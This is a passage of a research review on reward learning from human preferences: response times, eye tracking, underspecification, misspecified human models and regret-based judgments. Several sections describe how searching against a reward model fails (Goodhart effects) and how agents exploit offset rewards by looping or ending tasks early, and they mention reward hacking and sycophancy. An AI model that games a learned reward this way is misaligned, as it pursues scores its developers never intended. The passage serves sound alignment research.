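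In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to avoid these problems by comparing response times only within groups, such as one labeler's answers. They rank the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. They also add an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom of each ranking, so the model learns to score the chosen reply above the rejected one. With one comparison per group, the method is identical to Bradley–Terry. The method assumes only that faster answers in a group tend to reflect stronger preferences, so it doesn't require the drift-diffusion model.

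In simulations where some groups were slower than others, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as a Bradley–Terry model to perform equally well. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model replies. Response times performed poorly there, even after the researchers grouped comparisons by worker and accounted for length. They suspect this is because the workers also had to spend time rating the strength of each preference, judging several qualities separately and justifying their answers.

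The same method worked well when it ranked comparisons by how far four workers agreed. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, was 3 percentage points higher than with Bradley–Terry. The times themselves, rather than the ranking method, therefore probably caused the earlier failure. This is one dataset with an unusually demanding task, but it is the only test in these studies that uses the times people took to judge language-model replies. It deserves more weight than simulated gains when a developer is deciding whether to use response times.

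The MultiPref results also show why such tests need a control. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked the comparisons at random, the reward model still predicted held-out MultiPref choices better than their main Bradley–Terry model did, apparently because the ranking loss reduced overfitting. A developer who sees an improvement after adding response times should check whether shuffled times produce it too.

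### Adding gaze to the clock

Recording what a person looks at can also help explain a slow answer. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, tracked the eyes of 30 people choosing between mobile phone contracts. In their model, a contract's value is the sum of the values of its attributes. The model estimates those values from each person's choices, response times, and time spent looking at each attribute. They report that using all the data produced models closer to participants' actual preferences.

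Jiang and colleagues' model assumes that people look for less time at an attribute when the two contracts differ more in value on it, just as they answer faster when the contracts differ more overall. The model uses the same coefficients for both relationships, so the data can't support one and contradict the other. Earlier work by Pachur and colleagues casts doubt on the assumption about looking time, because it found that people looked more at gamble payoffs that differed more.

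The model also treats response times and looking times as independent once the values are known. But looking at the attributes takes up much of the response time, so a person who daydreams while staring at the price lengthens both. The model would then count one distraction as two pieces of evidence about the person's preferences.

### Using times to reject a model

Nearly all of this work uses response times to estimate preferences faster or more accurately, assuming that some account of how people decide is roughly right. Response times can also show that an account is wrong. In the basic drift-diffusion model, for example, a person who sees the same pair many times should take equally long on average whether they pick A or B. In difficult tasks, people's errors are often faster than their correct answers, so psychologists developed a version in which the evidence starts at a random point.

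Echenique and colleagues show that mean choice divided by mean time still equals v/a in that version. A researcher can therefore use the ratio to estimate preferences without knowing which version is right, but can't use it to find out. Telling the versions apart requires the full distribution of times, which Drew Fudenberg and colleagues used in a statistical test published in 2020. They estimate the drift and the boundary from the data, then check whether the times follow the distribution those values imply.

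One result from the money experiment suggests that the basic model would do poorly on such a test. Echenique and colleagues report that 95% of response times fell within one standard deviation of the model's predicted mean, and present this as a success. But if the model were exactly right, the share would be only about 75% to 85% over a wide range of preference strengths. People's times varied less than the model implies, perhaps because each one included a fairly constant period of reading and responding.

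Even a drift-diffusion model that passed every test would not show how people combine attributes. Its v is the overall strength of a preference, which could come from weighing everything or from looking at rent alone. Response times can help tell these rules apart if a researcher works out what each one implies for v. In the earlier table of flats, A beats C by 53 points to 52 in the weighted total and by 9 to 3 on rent. B beats C by 67 to 52 in the total and by 7 to 3 on rent. Someone using either rule would tend to pick A over C and B over C. If people decide faster when the difference that matters to them is larger, someone who weighs everything should take much longer to choose between A and C than between B and C, while someone who looks only at rent should choose slightly faster between A and C.

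Atun and colleagues used response times in this way to separate averaging from take-the-best, but the preference-learning studies don't. Echenique and colleagues come closest when they compare the drift-diffusion model with its rival, but they judge both models by how well they predict choices, and both use the same weighted sum of money and delay. A developer who recorded response times could run the test on choices between flats or between kidney patients at little extra expense. For choices between chatbot replies, the developer would first need a way to separate the time people spend deciding from the time they spend reading.

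## How models that agree on the training data disagree on new cases

Some people Keswani and colleagues interviewed cared whether a kidney patient had dependents, but not how many. Suppose such a person gives a patient 1 point for having any dependents and 0.1 points for each year of life gained. A developer fits a linear model to the person's choices, and it gives 1 point for each dependent and 0.1 points for each year. If every patient in the data has either no dependents or one, the model gives each patient the same score as the person's rule does. The two therefore predict the same probability for every pair of patients, and more data of the same kind would never distinguish the rule from the model.

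Now suppose patient A has four dependents and would gain 5 years, while patient B has one dependent and would gain 15. The table gives the scores and the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

| | Score for A | Score for B | Chance of choosing A | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's rule | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 27% | 73% |
| Linear model | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 88% | 12% |

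The linear model favours the wrong patient, and does so more confidently than the person favours the right one.

Choosing from a larger pool makes this mistake more likely. Suppose 1% of patients are like A, and the rest have at most one dependent and would gain at most 30 years. None of the rest can score more than 4 on the linear model, so the model picks a patient like A whenever one is available. A random pair includes such a patient only 2% of the time, so the model would look nearly perfect on random pairs. A pool of 10 includes one about 10% of the time, a pool of 100 about 63% of the time, and a pool of 1,000 almost always. In the largest pool, the best patient would score close to 4 by the person's rule, while the model's pick would score 1.5.

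The size of the loss depends on how many years patients with extra dependents could gain. If patients with four dependents could also gain anything up to 30 years, a pool of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. The model would pick the one who gained the most, typically about 27 years. That patient scores 3.7 by the person's rule, almost as high as the best.

Machine-learning researchers call the general problem underspecification. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, describes it as models with similar validation accuracy differing substantially on data unlike their training data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same data gave substantially different scores to identical answers, and that the differences weren't just a constant added to every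 score. Some of the models may still have ranked the answers in the same order, with wider gaps between the scores, and would then have given the same answer the highest score.

### Asking for new choices or looking at old ones

The developer could ask the person to choose between patients like A and B. Suppose the person answered five questions with the same score gaps as the choice between A and B, and chose the patient with fewer dependents in four of them. Those answers would be about 430 times as likely under the person's rule as under the linear model.

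Process data from the original cases do little to distinguish the person's rule from the linear model. Both use dependents and years, so a Mouselab log would look the same under either. Every pair also has the same score gap under both, so the drift-diffusion model predicts the same response times. A redesigned table could help, with one box showing whether a patient has dependents and another showing how many. Someone who never opens the second box probably isn't counting dependents, unless they have noticed that the number is always one.

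People's descriptions of how they decide could also differ. Keswani and colleagues showed their participants five descriptions, including one about checking whether attributes cross particular cutoffs and another about giving attributes priority weights. The person in the example does both, applying a cutoff to dependents and then adding points. Asking whether a second child makes any difference would be better. But that question is a new choice put into words, and someone who has never considered a patient with four children may not know the answer.

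Asking people to make new choices is usually the better test if the developer knows which cases to ask about and people can judge them. Their choices test the disputed prediction directly, without a theory of what a long look or a remark means. But sometimes only process data are available. For example, a hospital may have minutes of a committee's past decisions, but the members have retired and can't be asked about new cases. A developer may also need to choose a reward model before anyone has seen what an AI system trained on it will produce, or the new outputs may be too complicated for people to judge, like a long computer program.

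Process data can also help a developer decide which new choices to ask people to make. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a preference label doesn't record which features decided the choice or how much each one mattered. A developer can't vary every feature of a reply, but if people explain their choices by saying "she has a child", the developer knows to try varying the number of children.

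### How much a small error can matter

The linear model was wrong about what the person valued. Developers can also be wrong about how people's values lead to their behaviour. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how far this second kind of error can distort the inferred reward. They measured the error by KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its probability under the model, averaged over the person's actual behaviour. It is zero for a perfect model.

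Their first theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. It shows that for any data and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes in every situation, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared distance between the two rewards is more than half the largest squared distance between any two possible rewards.

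In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers are more rewarding. The only choice in the data is the number 1, so the developer infers that θ is close to 1. But when θ is almost 0, a strange bias makes this person give a tiny interval around 1 a billion times its normal weight. The interval is so narrow that the bias barely affects their behaviour overall, but it means the true θ could be almost 0.

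Real people are unlikely to have biases aimed at the exact actions in a dataset, as Hong and colleagues also note. The construction also doesn't apply directly to choices between two replies, because these have no narrow interval in which to place a bias.

The second theorem gives a guarantee under an extra condition:

average squared reward error ≤ 2D / c

Here D is the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model, averaged over the situations the person meets while providing data. The left side averages over the datasets the person might produce. The condition, strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere as the reward parameters change.

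In a simplified version of the argument, with plenty of data, the assumed model's average loss at the true reward is at most D above its lowest value. The loss curves upwards at a rate of at least c, so if the true reward is a distance d from the lowest point, the loss there is at least cd²/2 above the lowest value. So cd²/2 is at most D, which means d is at most √(2D/c). If D is 0.02, the typical error is at most 0.2 when c is 1, and at most 2 when c is 0.01.

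Log-concavity implies that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate never makes them prefer vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate this condition. In that task, going up is the best move when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The theorem does not limit the error in the kidney example. Suppose the model has one weight for the first dependent and another for each further dependent, so that it can represent both the person's rule and the linear one. No patient in the data has a second dependent, so changing the second weight does not change any prediction on the data. The loss is therefore flat in that direction, and c is zero. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward fits the data best, which is false here.

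Even when the conditions hold, D covers only the situations in which the person provided data, but developers often infer a reward to use elsewhere. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments would greatly amplify a small disagreement between the inferred reward and the true one. They therefore bound the error in the reward's parameters, but not how badly an AI system might perform in an unknown environment.

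The limits can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive a limit for people who care too little about the future. In a task with five actions and rewards of up to 3, if the person multiplies the value of a reward by 0.97 for each step of delay and the model assumes 0.98, the theorem limits the divergence to 500. A model that treated all five actions as equally likely could never have a divergence above 1.6.

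### Grids, landers and discount rates

Their experiments were more encouraging, because the error in the inferred reward stayed small when the divergence was small. In simulated grids, people chose between a distant goal and a nearer, smaller reward, but they underestimated their chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander, simulated pilots misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly.

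Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then added it in increasing proportions to a model that treated the players as near-optimal. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the combined model behaved more like the players. This supports the second theorem, but each experiment inferred only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, so none could reveal an attribute that matters only in new cases.

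Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, compare reward functions using a measure that is zero only when both rank all policies in the same order. They object to using the distance between the functions, because two with tiny values and opposite signs are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. They prove that, under their measure, even a slightly wrong discount rate, the factor by which people devalue rewards at each step, removes any guarantee of a small error.

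Models that agree on the training data can disagree on new cases because some parts of a reward can cancel out. Suppose a person has a discount factor of 0.99, and gets 990 for entering a room and loses 1,000 for leaving it one step later. The loss counts as 990 at the time of entering, so the room doesn't affect the person's behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.98, the loss counts as only 980, and each visit gains 10. An AI system using that factor might keep going in and out of a room that the person had no reason to visit.

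Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small mistakes about how actions change the world. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) also finds that an inaccurate model of the world adds error to the inferred reward, beyond the error from limited data. These problems are serious when inferring rewards from long sequences of actions, but they matter less when a labeler picks between two finished replies. Skalse and Abate's results concern guarantees that cover every possible reward, so they don't show that large errors are typical. They suggest that developers might avoid some of the problems by ruling out certain rewards in advance.

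### Mistaking a bias for noise

Developers usually assume that people are noisily rational. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with systematic biases, such as optimism and short-sightedness, and had software infer their rewards from their actions. When the software assumed noisy rationality, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the actions and kept its initial guess.

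In one grid, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because the larger one is too far away to notice. A noisily rational person would do this only if the nearby reward was not much smaller than the distant one. Software that assumes the person is noisily rational therefore overestimates how much they value the nearby reward.

The software usually did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. It also did better when it correctly modeled a person as short-sighted but used the wrong formula for short-sightedness than when it assumed noisy rationality. This makes process data more promising, since they may reveal the kind of bias better than its exact strength. If someone planning a route in Mouselab never opens the boxes for later payoffs, they are probably not looking far ahead, though calling this a bias rather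 than a preference still requires a normative assumption.

A correctly modelled bias can even make behaviour more informative. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers with four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their reward, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour provided about half the information needed to identify the reward. The researchers used simulated people because they could not have checked an inferred reward against a real person's true one.

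### Options the person never considered

A developer can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all they noticed. If a robot assumes that the shopper also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts, it will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

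Freedman and colleagues used simulated grids containing lava to test what happens when a robot has the wrong list of the paths a person could take. A simulated person demonstrated the best path available to them, and the robot inferred their reward by comparing that path with the ones on its list. The researchers measured how much reward the robot lost because its list was wrong. When the best path overall was both available to the person and on the robot's list, the average loss was close to zero. When it was only on the robot's list, the average loss was 0.23 if that list also included all the person's real options, and 2.06 if it left some out.

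The median loss was zero in every group, so a few very bad cases account for much of the average. The worst cases occur when every other path on the robot's list is better than the one the person took. Someone with two bad options might take the path with slightly less lava. If all the other paths on the robot's list have even less, the robot infers that the person likes lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a longer list, which makes the worst cases less likely. This wouldn't help with the peanuts, because the robot's list already includes a packet the shopper never noticed.

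Process data are a much better test here than they were for the dependents. An eye tracker could show that the shopper never looked at the cheaper packet, and interpreting this takes much less theory than working out how heavily someone weighs price. A website could record whether a labeler scrolled to the end of both replies. Showing the shopper both packets and asking for a new choice would also work, but the developer would first have to suspect that the shopper had missed one.

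### When people don't follow the Bradley–Terry model

People's choices can also violate the Bradley–Terry model, for example if their preferences are circular, or if they judge clips by the quality of the decisions rather than by total reward. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that fitting in such cases finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to people's preferences. Closeness is averaged over pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data, so a pair that nobody compared has no influence.

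More data can't remove this kind of error. When simulated preferences violated the model, going from 128 to 131,072 comparisons reduced the average error in the predicted probabilities from 10.2 percentage points to 6.6. When the preferences followed the model, the error fell from 6.9 points to 2.8.

Pukdee and colleagues also measure how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in new cases. For any two scoring functions that the developer might fit, they divide the functions' disagreement on the training pairs by their disagreement on the new cases. The connectivity of the data is the lowest such ratio. In the kidney example, connectivity is zero because the person's rule and the linear model never disagree on the training pairs but do disagree about patients with four dependents.

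The researchers then trained reward models on four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general-purpose comparisons. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right on 82% of test pairs. One trained on SHP, which had the highest connectivity to the test pairs, was right on 78%. Two datasets that emphasise safety had much lower connectivity, and models trained on them were right on 74% and 75%. Another reward model provided the test labels, so these figures don't directly measure agreement with people.

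A poor fit can reverse a comparison between groups of answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs four answers, a, b, c and d, with partly circular preferences in which b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time, and c beats b 64% of the time. The log-odds favour a and b over c and d when averaged over pairs that match one of the first two answers with one of the last two. But the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives c and d the higher average score.

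One solution is a more flexible model that learns each pair of replies separately and can therefore represent circular preferences. But *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) shows that this flexibility is a disadvantage if people's preferences do follow scores. A model with scores can combine evidence from every comparison that involves a reply, while the flexible one can't. With K replies, the upper limit on the flexible model's error is larger by a factor of about √K, or about ten for 100 replies. This gives an AI system more room to find replies that the model overrates.

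Adding flexibility only where people's choices seem to call for it would require less data. For example, the two-stage model by Cousins and colleagues can represent a threshold in the number of dependents. But the data must still include the relevant cases. Participant P4 never saw a patient with more than two dependents, so P4's choices can't show how the model should treat a third.

### Searching for high scores

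Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested what happens when a simulated robot searches for actions that a reward model scores highly. The robot starts with a policy copied from demonstrations. At each step it generates 256 variations on its plan and gives more weight to those with higher scores, and a harder search puts more weight on the highest-scoring variations.

In one task, the robot had to open a drawer. One researcher compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing which was better, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they could decide. A reward model trained on these labels was 97% accurate on held-out data, the highest in the study. The copied policy opened the drawer in all ten runs, but the robot failed in all 20 runs that used a hard search against this reward model.

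The missing labels mattered more than the few wrong ones. The researcher had been unable to decide on 55 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose provided the true order for every pair, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs, but when they did so for only the pairs the researcher had decided, it never opened. The robot needed the reward model to rank very similar plans correctly, and high accuracy on easier pairs didn't show whether the model could do that. Another reward model had a held-out accuracy of 88%, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true value of the robot's candidate plans.

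Choosing from a pool had a similar effect. With a reward model trained on 500 simulated labels, picking the action it rated highest out of 16 earned 530 points on the drawer task, compared with 755 for taking one action without selection. With 2,000 labels, picking the highest-rated action helped at every pool size tested. Searching hard doesn't always do harm, since on a window-opening task it improved results at every label count tested.

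Collecting labels on the robot's own attempts helped more than any other remedy tested. When half of the 500 labels came from those attempts, the return from a hard search rose from 504 to 834. But a simulated labeler provided these labels. Bakshi and Bose each compared 100 pairs of the robot's candidate plans and called about 70% of them ties. People's new choices may therefore be least informative in the cases where a developer most needs them. In those cases, asking people what they looked for in the clips, such as whether the robot's hand touched the handle, might be more useful than asking them to pick again.

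## Whether people judge behaviour by its rewards or by the quality of its decisions

Someone who prefers one short clip of a robot to another could be judging what the robot achieved in the clip or how sensibly it was going about the task. For example, a clip may end before the robot has touched the drawer it is reaching for, so it shows a sensible approach but no result. Developers have to assume one basis or the other when they fit a reward model, and one line of research has compared the two assumptions.

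Christiano and colleagues made the usual assumption, that people add up the rewards in each clip. This sum, called the partial return and written R, serves as the clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. When every action has a predictable result, the regret of a clip is

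regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

where V is the most reward an agent could still collect from a given position. The clip with less regret is more likely to win:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, and two clips both start six steps away. In clip A the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the first model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The best possible total from the start is −6. Clip A ends four steps from the goal, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. Clip B ends eight steps away, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. The regret model therefore gives clip A a 98% chance of being preferred.

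The partial return and regret models also treat luck differently. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, even if the ticket was a bad bet. When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues define regret by an action's average result, so buying the winning ticket has as much regret as buying a losing one.

When actions have predictable results, the two models agree about clips that start in the same place and run to the end of the task. Cutting behaviour into short clips makes them disagree. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates people's preferences between whole runs for this reason, although longer clips make it harder to work out which actions a person liked.

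### Fifty people and a delivery van

Knox and colleagues taught participants to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1, or $2 on brick. Coins added $1 and roadblocks subtracted $1. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, mostly three moves long. The researchers excluded 93 of the 143 participants for failing a quiz about the task or preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

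The researchers had taught participants the rewards, so they could calculate each clip's partial return and regret directly. On held-out preferences, the average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the partial return model typically gave people's answers a probability of about 54% and the regret model about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Regret's advantage is small, especially since the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree.

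A second analysis is more convincing. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more (a correlation of about 0.3). Partial return can't explain this, because it predicts the same choice probability for all of those pairs.

The researchers also fitted a model with separate weights for the three parts of regret. With the weight on the reward within the clip set to 1, the weight was 0.94 for the value of the end position and 0.53 for the value of the start position. This model fitted best, with a loss of 0.55. Participants seem to have cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about what it earned, but to have made only about half the full allowance for where it began. The 0.53 could also be an average across two groups, one that made the full allowance and one that made none.

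The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best possible behaviour, which is hard for someone watching an unfamiliar robot. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) instead assume that people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the reward they believe will follow. A person who wrongly thinks a road is closed would then dislike a clip in which the van heads for it. Marklund and Van Roy show that software can still infer people's goals, whatever they believe. *SP3O* (2026) also rejects the regret model's assumptions as too demanding, and assumes only that people understand what the agent in the clip would go on to do.

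### What unlimited preferences would reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that if people followed the regret model exactly and compared every possible pair of clips any number of times, their preferences would identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. Clips of the best behaviour have zero regret and all others have more, so the best behaviour always ranks highest.

Preferences based on partial return don't guarantee this. If a developer adds 2 points to every step in the goal example, each step earns 1 point instead of losing 1, so the best behaviour is to avoid the goal forever. But two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the preferences between them don't change.

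Judging clips by reward can also hide whether a gamble is worth taking. Suppose an agent can take nothing for certain, or accept an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. A person who always chose the clip with more reward would rank winning first, playing safe second and losing third with either prize, so a researcher couldn't tell from their choices whether the agent should gamble. A person who judged by regret would prefer even a lost gamble to playing safe if the prize were 11, but not if it were 9. If people who judged by reward sometimes chose the worse clip, a researcher could estimate the prize from how often they did so, but only if their errors closely followed the assumed formula.

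These proofs concern how much preferences would reveal if people followed a model, so they are no evidence that people do follow it. They do help explain how well the learned rewards worked. In 100 simulated grids, Knox and colleagues used each model to generate preferences and then to learn rewards from them. With 300 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving in 97 grids and the partial return model in 86. With human preferences, both models always led to near-optimal driving when given about 180 or more. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often.

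Partial return did this well only after the researchers collected more preferences to help it. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1, it scored −12.7 on the first 1,437 human preferences, while regret scored 0.999. The added preferences included pairs in which one clip ended early. The clips in those pairs contain different numbers of moves, so a constant added to every move's reward no longer cancels out. When the researchers removed only the early-ending clips, the score went back to −12.7. The failure therefore came mostly from the choice of clips, so it is weak evidence about how people compared them.

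### When regret passes for reward

Most developers still assume that people judge behaviour by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out what software built on that assumption learns if people judge by regret instead.

Both models add up a number for each step and compare the totals. If people judge by regret, the number that software fits to each step is the action's advantage, which is how it compares with the best action available. The best action has an advantage of 0, and any worse action has a negative advantage. In the goal example, every step has a reward of −1, but a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2.

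Using advantages as rewards is harmless if the best action in every situation scores exactly 0. An agent can then collect at most 0, and only by taking a best action every time. It may also learn faster, because each score shows immediately whether a step was good.

Fitted scores can still be wrong by a constant, though, because adding the same amount to every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips scores higher. If software adds 1.5 to every step, a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. An agent can then gain 1 point per round trip by going back and forth, so it has no reason to reach the goal. If every round trip loses points, the agent will end the task as soon as it can, which is a mistake when the task is meant to continue.

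Knox and colleagues compared agents that added up the scores with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and in 73 of those, the better agent could be correctly predicted from whether the best round trip had a positive or negative total score. Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change which action scores highest. The problem is also reduced by including clips that continue after the task has ended, with a fixed reward of 0.

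The proof that the mistake is harmless also assumes that people subtract the full value of a clip's starting position, but the delivery participants subtracted only about half. Suppose a person scores each move by its reward, plus the value of the end position, minus half the value of the start position, and software learns these scores exactly. The value of a position is what the van can still earn from it, which is $50 next to the destination and $49 one square further back. Delivering scores 50 + 0 − 25 = 25. Backing away scores −1 + 49 − 25 = 23, and returning scores −1 + 50 − 24.5 = 24.5. An agent maximising its total score would go back and forth, gaining 47.5 per round trip, and never deliver anything.

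The reward functions in the delivery study were unlikely to go wrong in this way because they could give points for only six features, and being near the destination was not one of them. A neural network could give points for being near the destination. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), which also models choices as depending on both realised and anticipated rewards, is named after this kind of error.

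For chatbots, the two interpretations have so far led to the same training. The developers of InstructGPT and ChatGPT treated each reply as a complete task, so they trained the model to maximise the score of a single reply rather than the total over a conversation. The choice of interpretation would matter if developers added up scores, for example over an agent's many actions. A constant error in every score could then give the agent a reason to prolong a task or end it early.

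The 2023 result partly supports the view that predicting choices is enough, because a developer can misunderstand how people judge clips and still train a good agent. But a developer who doesn't know whether the fitted numbers are rewards or advantages can't tell whether it is safe to add them up.

### Changing people to fit the model

A developer could try to get people to judge behaviour the way a model assumes, instead of finding a model that fits how they already judge it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, mostly with the same delivery task.

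In the first experiment, participants saw each clip's partial return or regret next to it, though the researchers didn't tell them to use it. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of these quantities, practised using it to choose between clips, and got feedback on their answers. In a follow-up, participants had the same training but then judged clips of a spaceship in a new task with different rewards. The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", and the others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

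The table gives the share of preferences that matched the model the researchers were aiming for, first in the control group and then in the group they tried to influence. Participants could also call two clips the same, so guessing wouldn't necessarily match the model 50% of the time.

| Method | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
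| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The preferences of all four control groups matched regret better than partial return, which agrees with the 2022 study. This left less room for training to move people towards regret. People who had learned to calculate regret before switching to the spaceship task found it harder to stay focused than those who had learned partial return, which may be why their training had no effect on that task.

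Changing the question made little difference in a version of the task where tunnels sent the van to a random exit. The match with regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2% when people were asked about decision-making, but this could easily be chance.

The large effects of showing the figures and of training are unlikely to be flukes, but the small groups make their exact size uncertain. The statistical tests treated each preference as a separate observation, although each person in the smaller experiments judged about 50 pairs. In the training experiment, the researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Training in regret may also have taught people the task itself better, since their preferences fitted partial return slightly better than the control group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that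 better knowledge of the rewards can't be the main explanation, because each trained group's preferences fitted its own target model best.

Making people follow a model more closely didn't always produce a better reward function. Showing them either figure helped, and so did training them in regret. Training them in partial return led to worse driving than no training, even though they followed the model much more closely. The pairs in that experiment included too few of the early-ending clips that partial return requires, and even following the model perfectly wouldn't have supplied the missing information. Adding 50 simulated preferences about such clips improved the results.

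These experiments test how people decide, because every group in an experiment learned the same rewards and the researchers changed only how people turned them into a choice. The choices changed a great deal, so a developer who wants to infer rewards from choices has to know what people thought they were judging.

### Correcting the data or shaping the person

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present their method as a way to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. A clearer question can do this. "Which path do you prefer?" leaves unclear whether the van's future counts, so two people with identical values might answer differently. Telling them whether to consider it removes the ambiguity.

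Training went further, teaching participants that one quantity always identifies the better path and marking other answers wrong. When the researchers asked participants how often they agreed with what they were taught, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those trained in partial return averaged 4.2 and those trained in regret averaged 6.3. Many of those trained in partial return apparently gave answers they didn't fully believe.

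Such answers can still be accurate, because a person can correctly report which van has earned more so far while thinking the other van is driving better. If the software treats the answer as a report about earnings, it can compute the best long-term behaviour itself. The answer becomes misleading if a developer later presents it as the person's overall judgment or uses it to fit a model that assumes regret.

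The experiments can't show whether training changes people's own values, because the researchers assigned the values, in dollars. In ordinary labelling, people use their own values, and nobody has a set of correct answers to check theirs against. Someone who spends hours ignoring what happens after a clip might start to care less about it. Labellers also change their answers for their own reasons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm. A developer could check for unwanted effects by asking people to perform the task themselves before and after the training, and comparing what they try to achieve.

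Teaching people to judge by regret raises fewer concerns of this kind, since most participants agreed with it and untrained people already tended to judge that way. However, judging by regret takes more effort and relies on people knowing what good behaviour looks like.

### A proposed test with process data

All of these comparisons between models are based on people's choices, which don't directly show how they decided. A person who prefers the van that moves towards its destination may never have thought about the best possible route. They might just pick the van that ends up nearer, which often gives the same answer as the regret model. People allowed for the starting position only half as much as that model predicts, which fits this simpler rule fairly well.

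Process data could help separate these possibilities, though none of the three papers includes the test proposed here. Participants would see two clips on a new map each time, so they couldn't rely on memory. The clips would start from different squares, because the starting square's value cancels out when both clips share it. Boxes would hide the map until participants opened them, as in Mouselab. The table shows what someone following each rule would need to see.

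| Rule | Rewards along the path | Destination and route from the end | Best route from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | No |
| Reward so far plus what should follow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regret | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whichever ends nearer | No | Destination only | No |

Researchers would first record the look-ups of people trained to follow each rule. They could then compare untrained people's look-ups with these recordings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have already developed the training for two of the rules.

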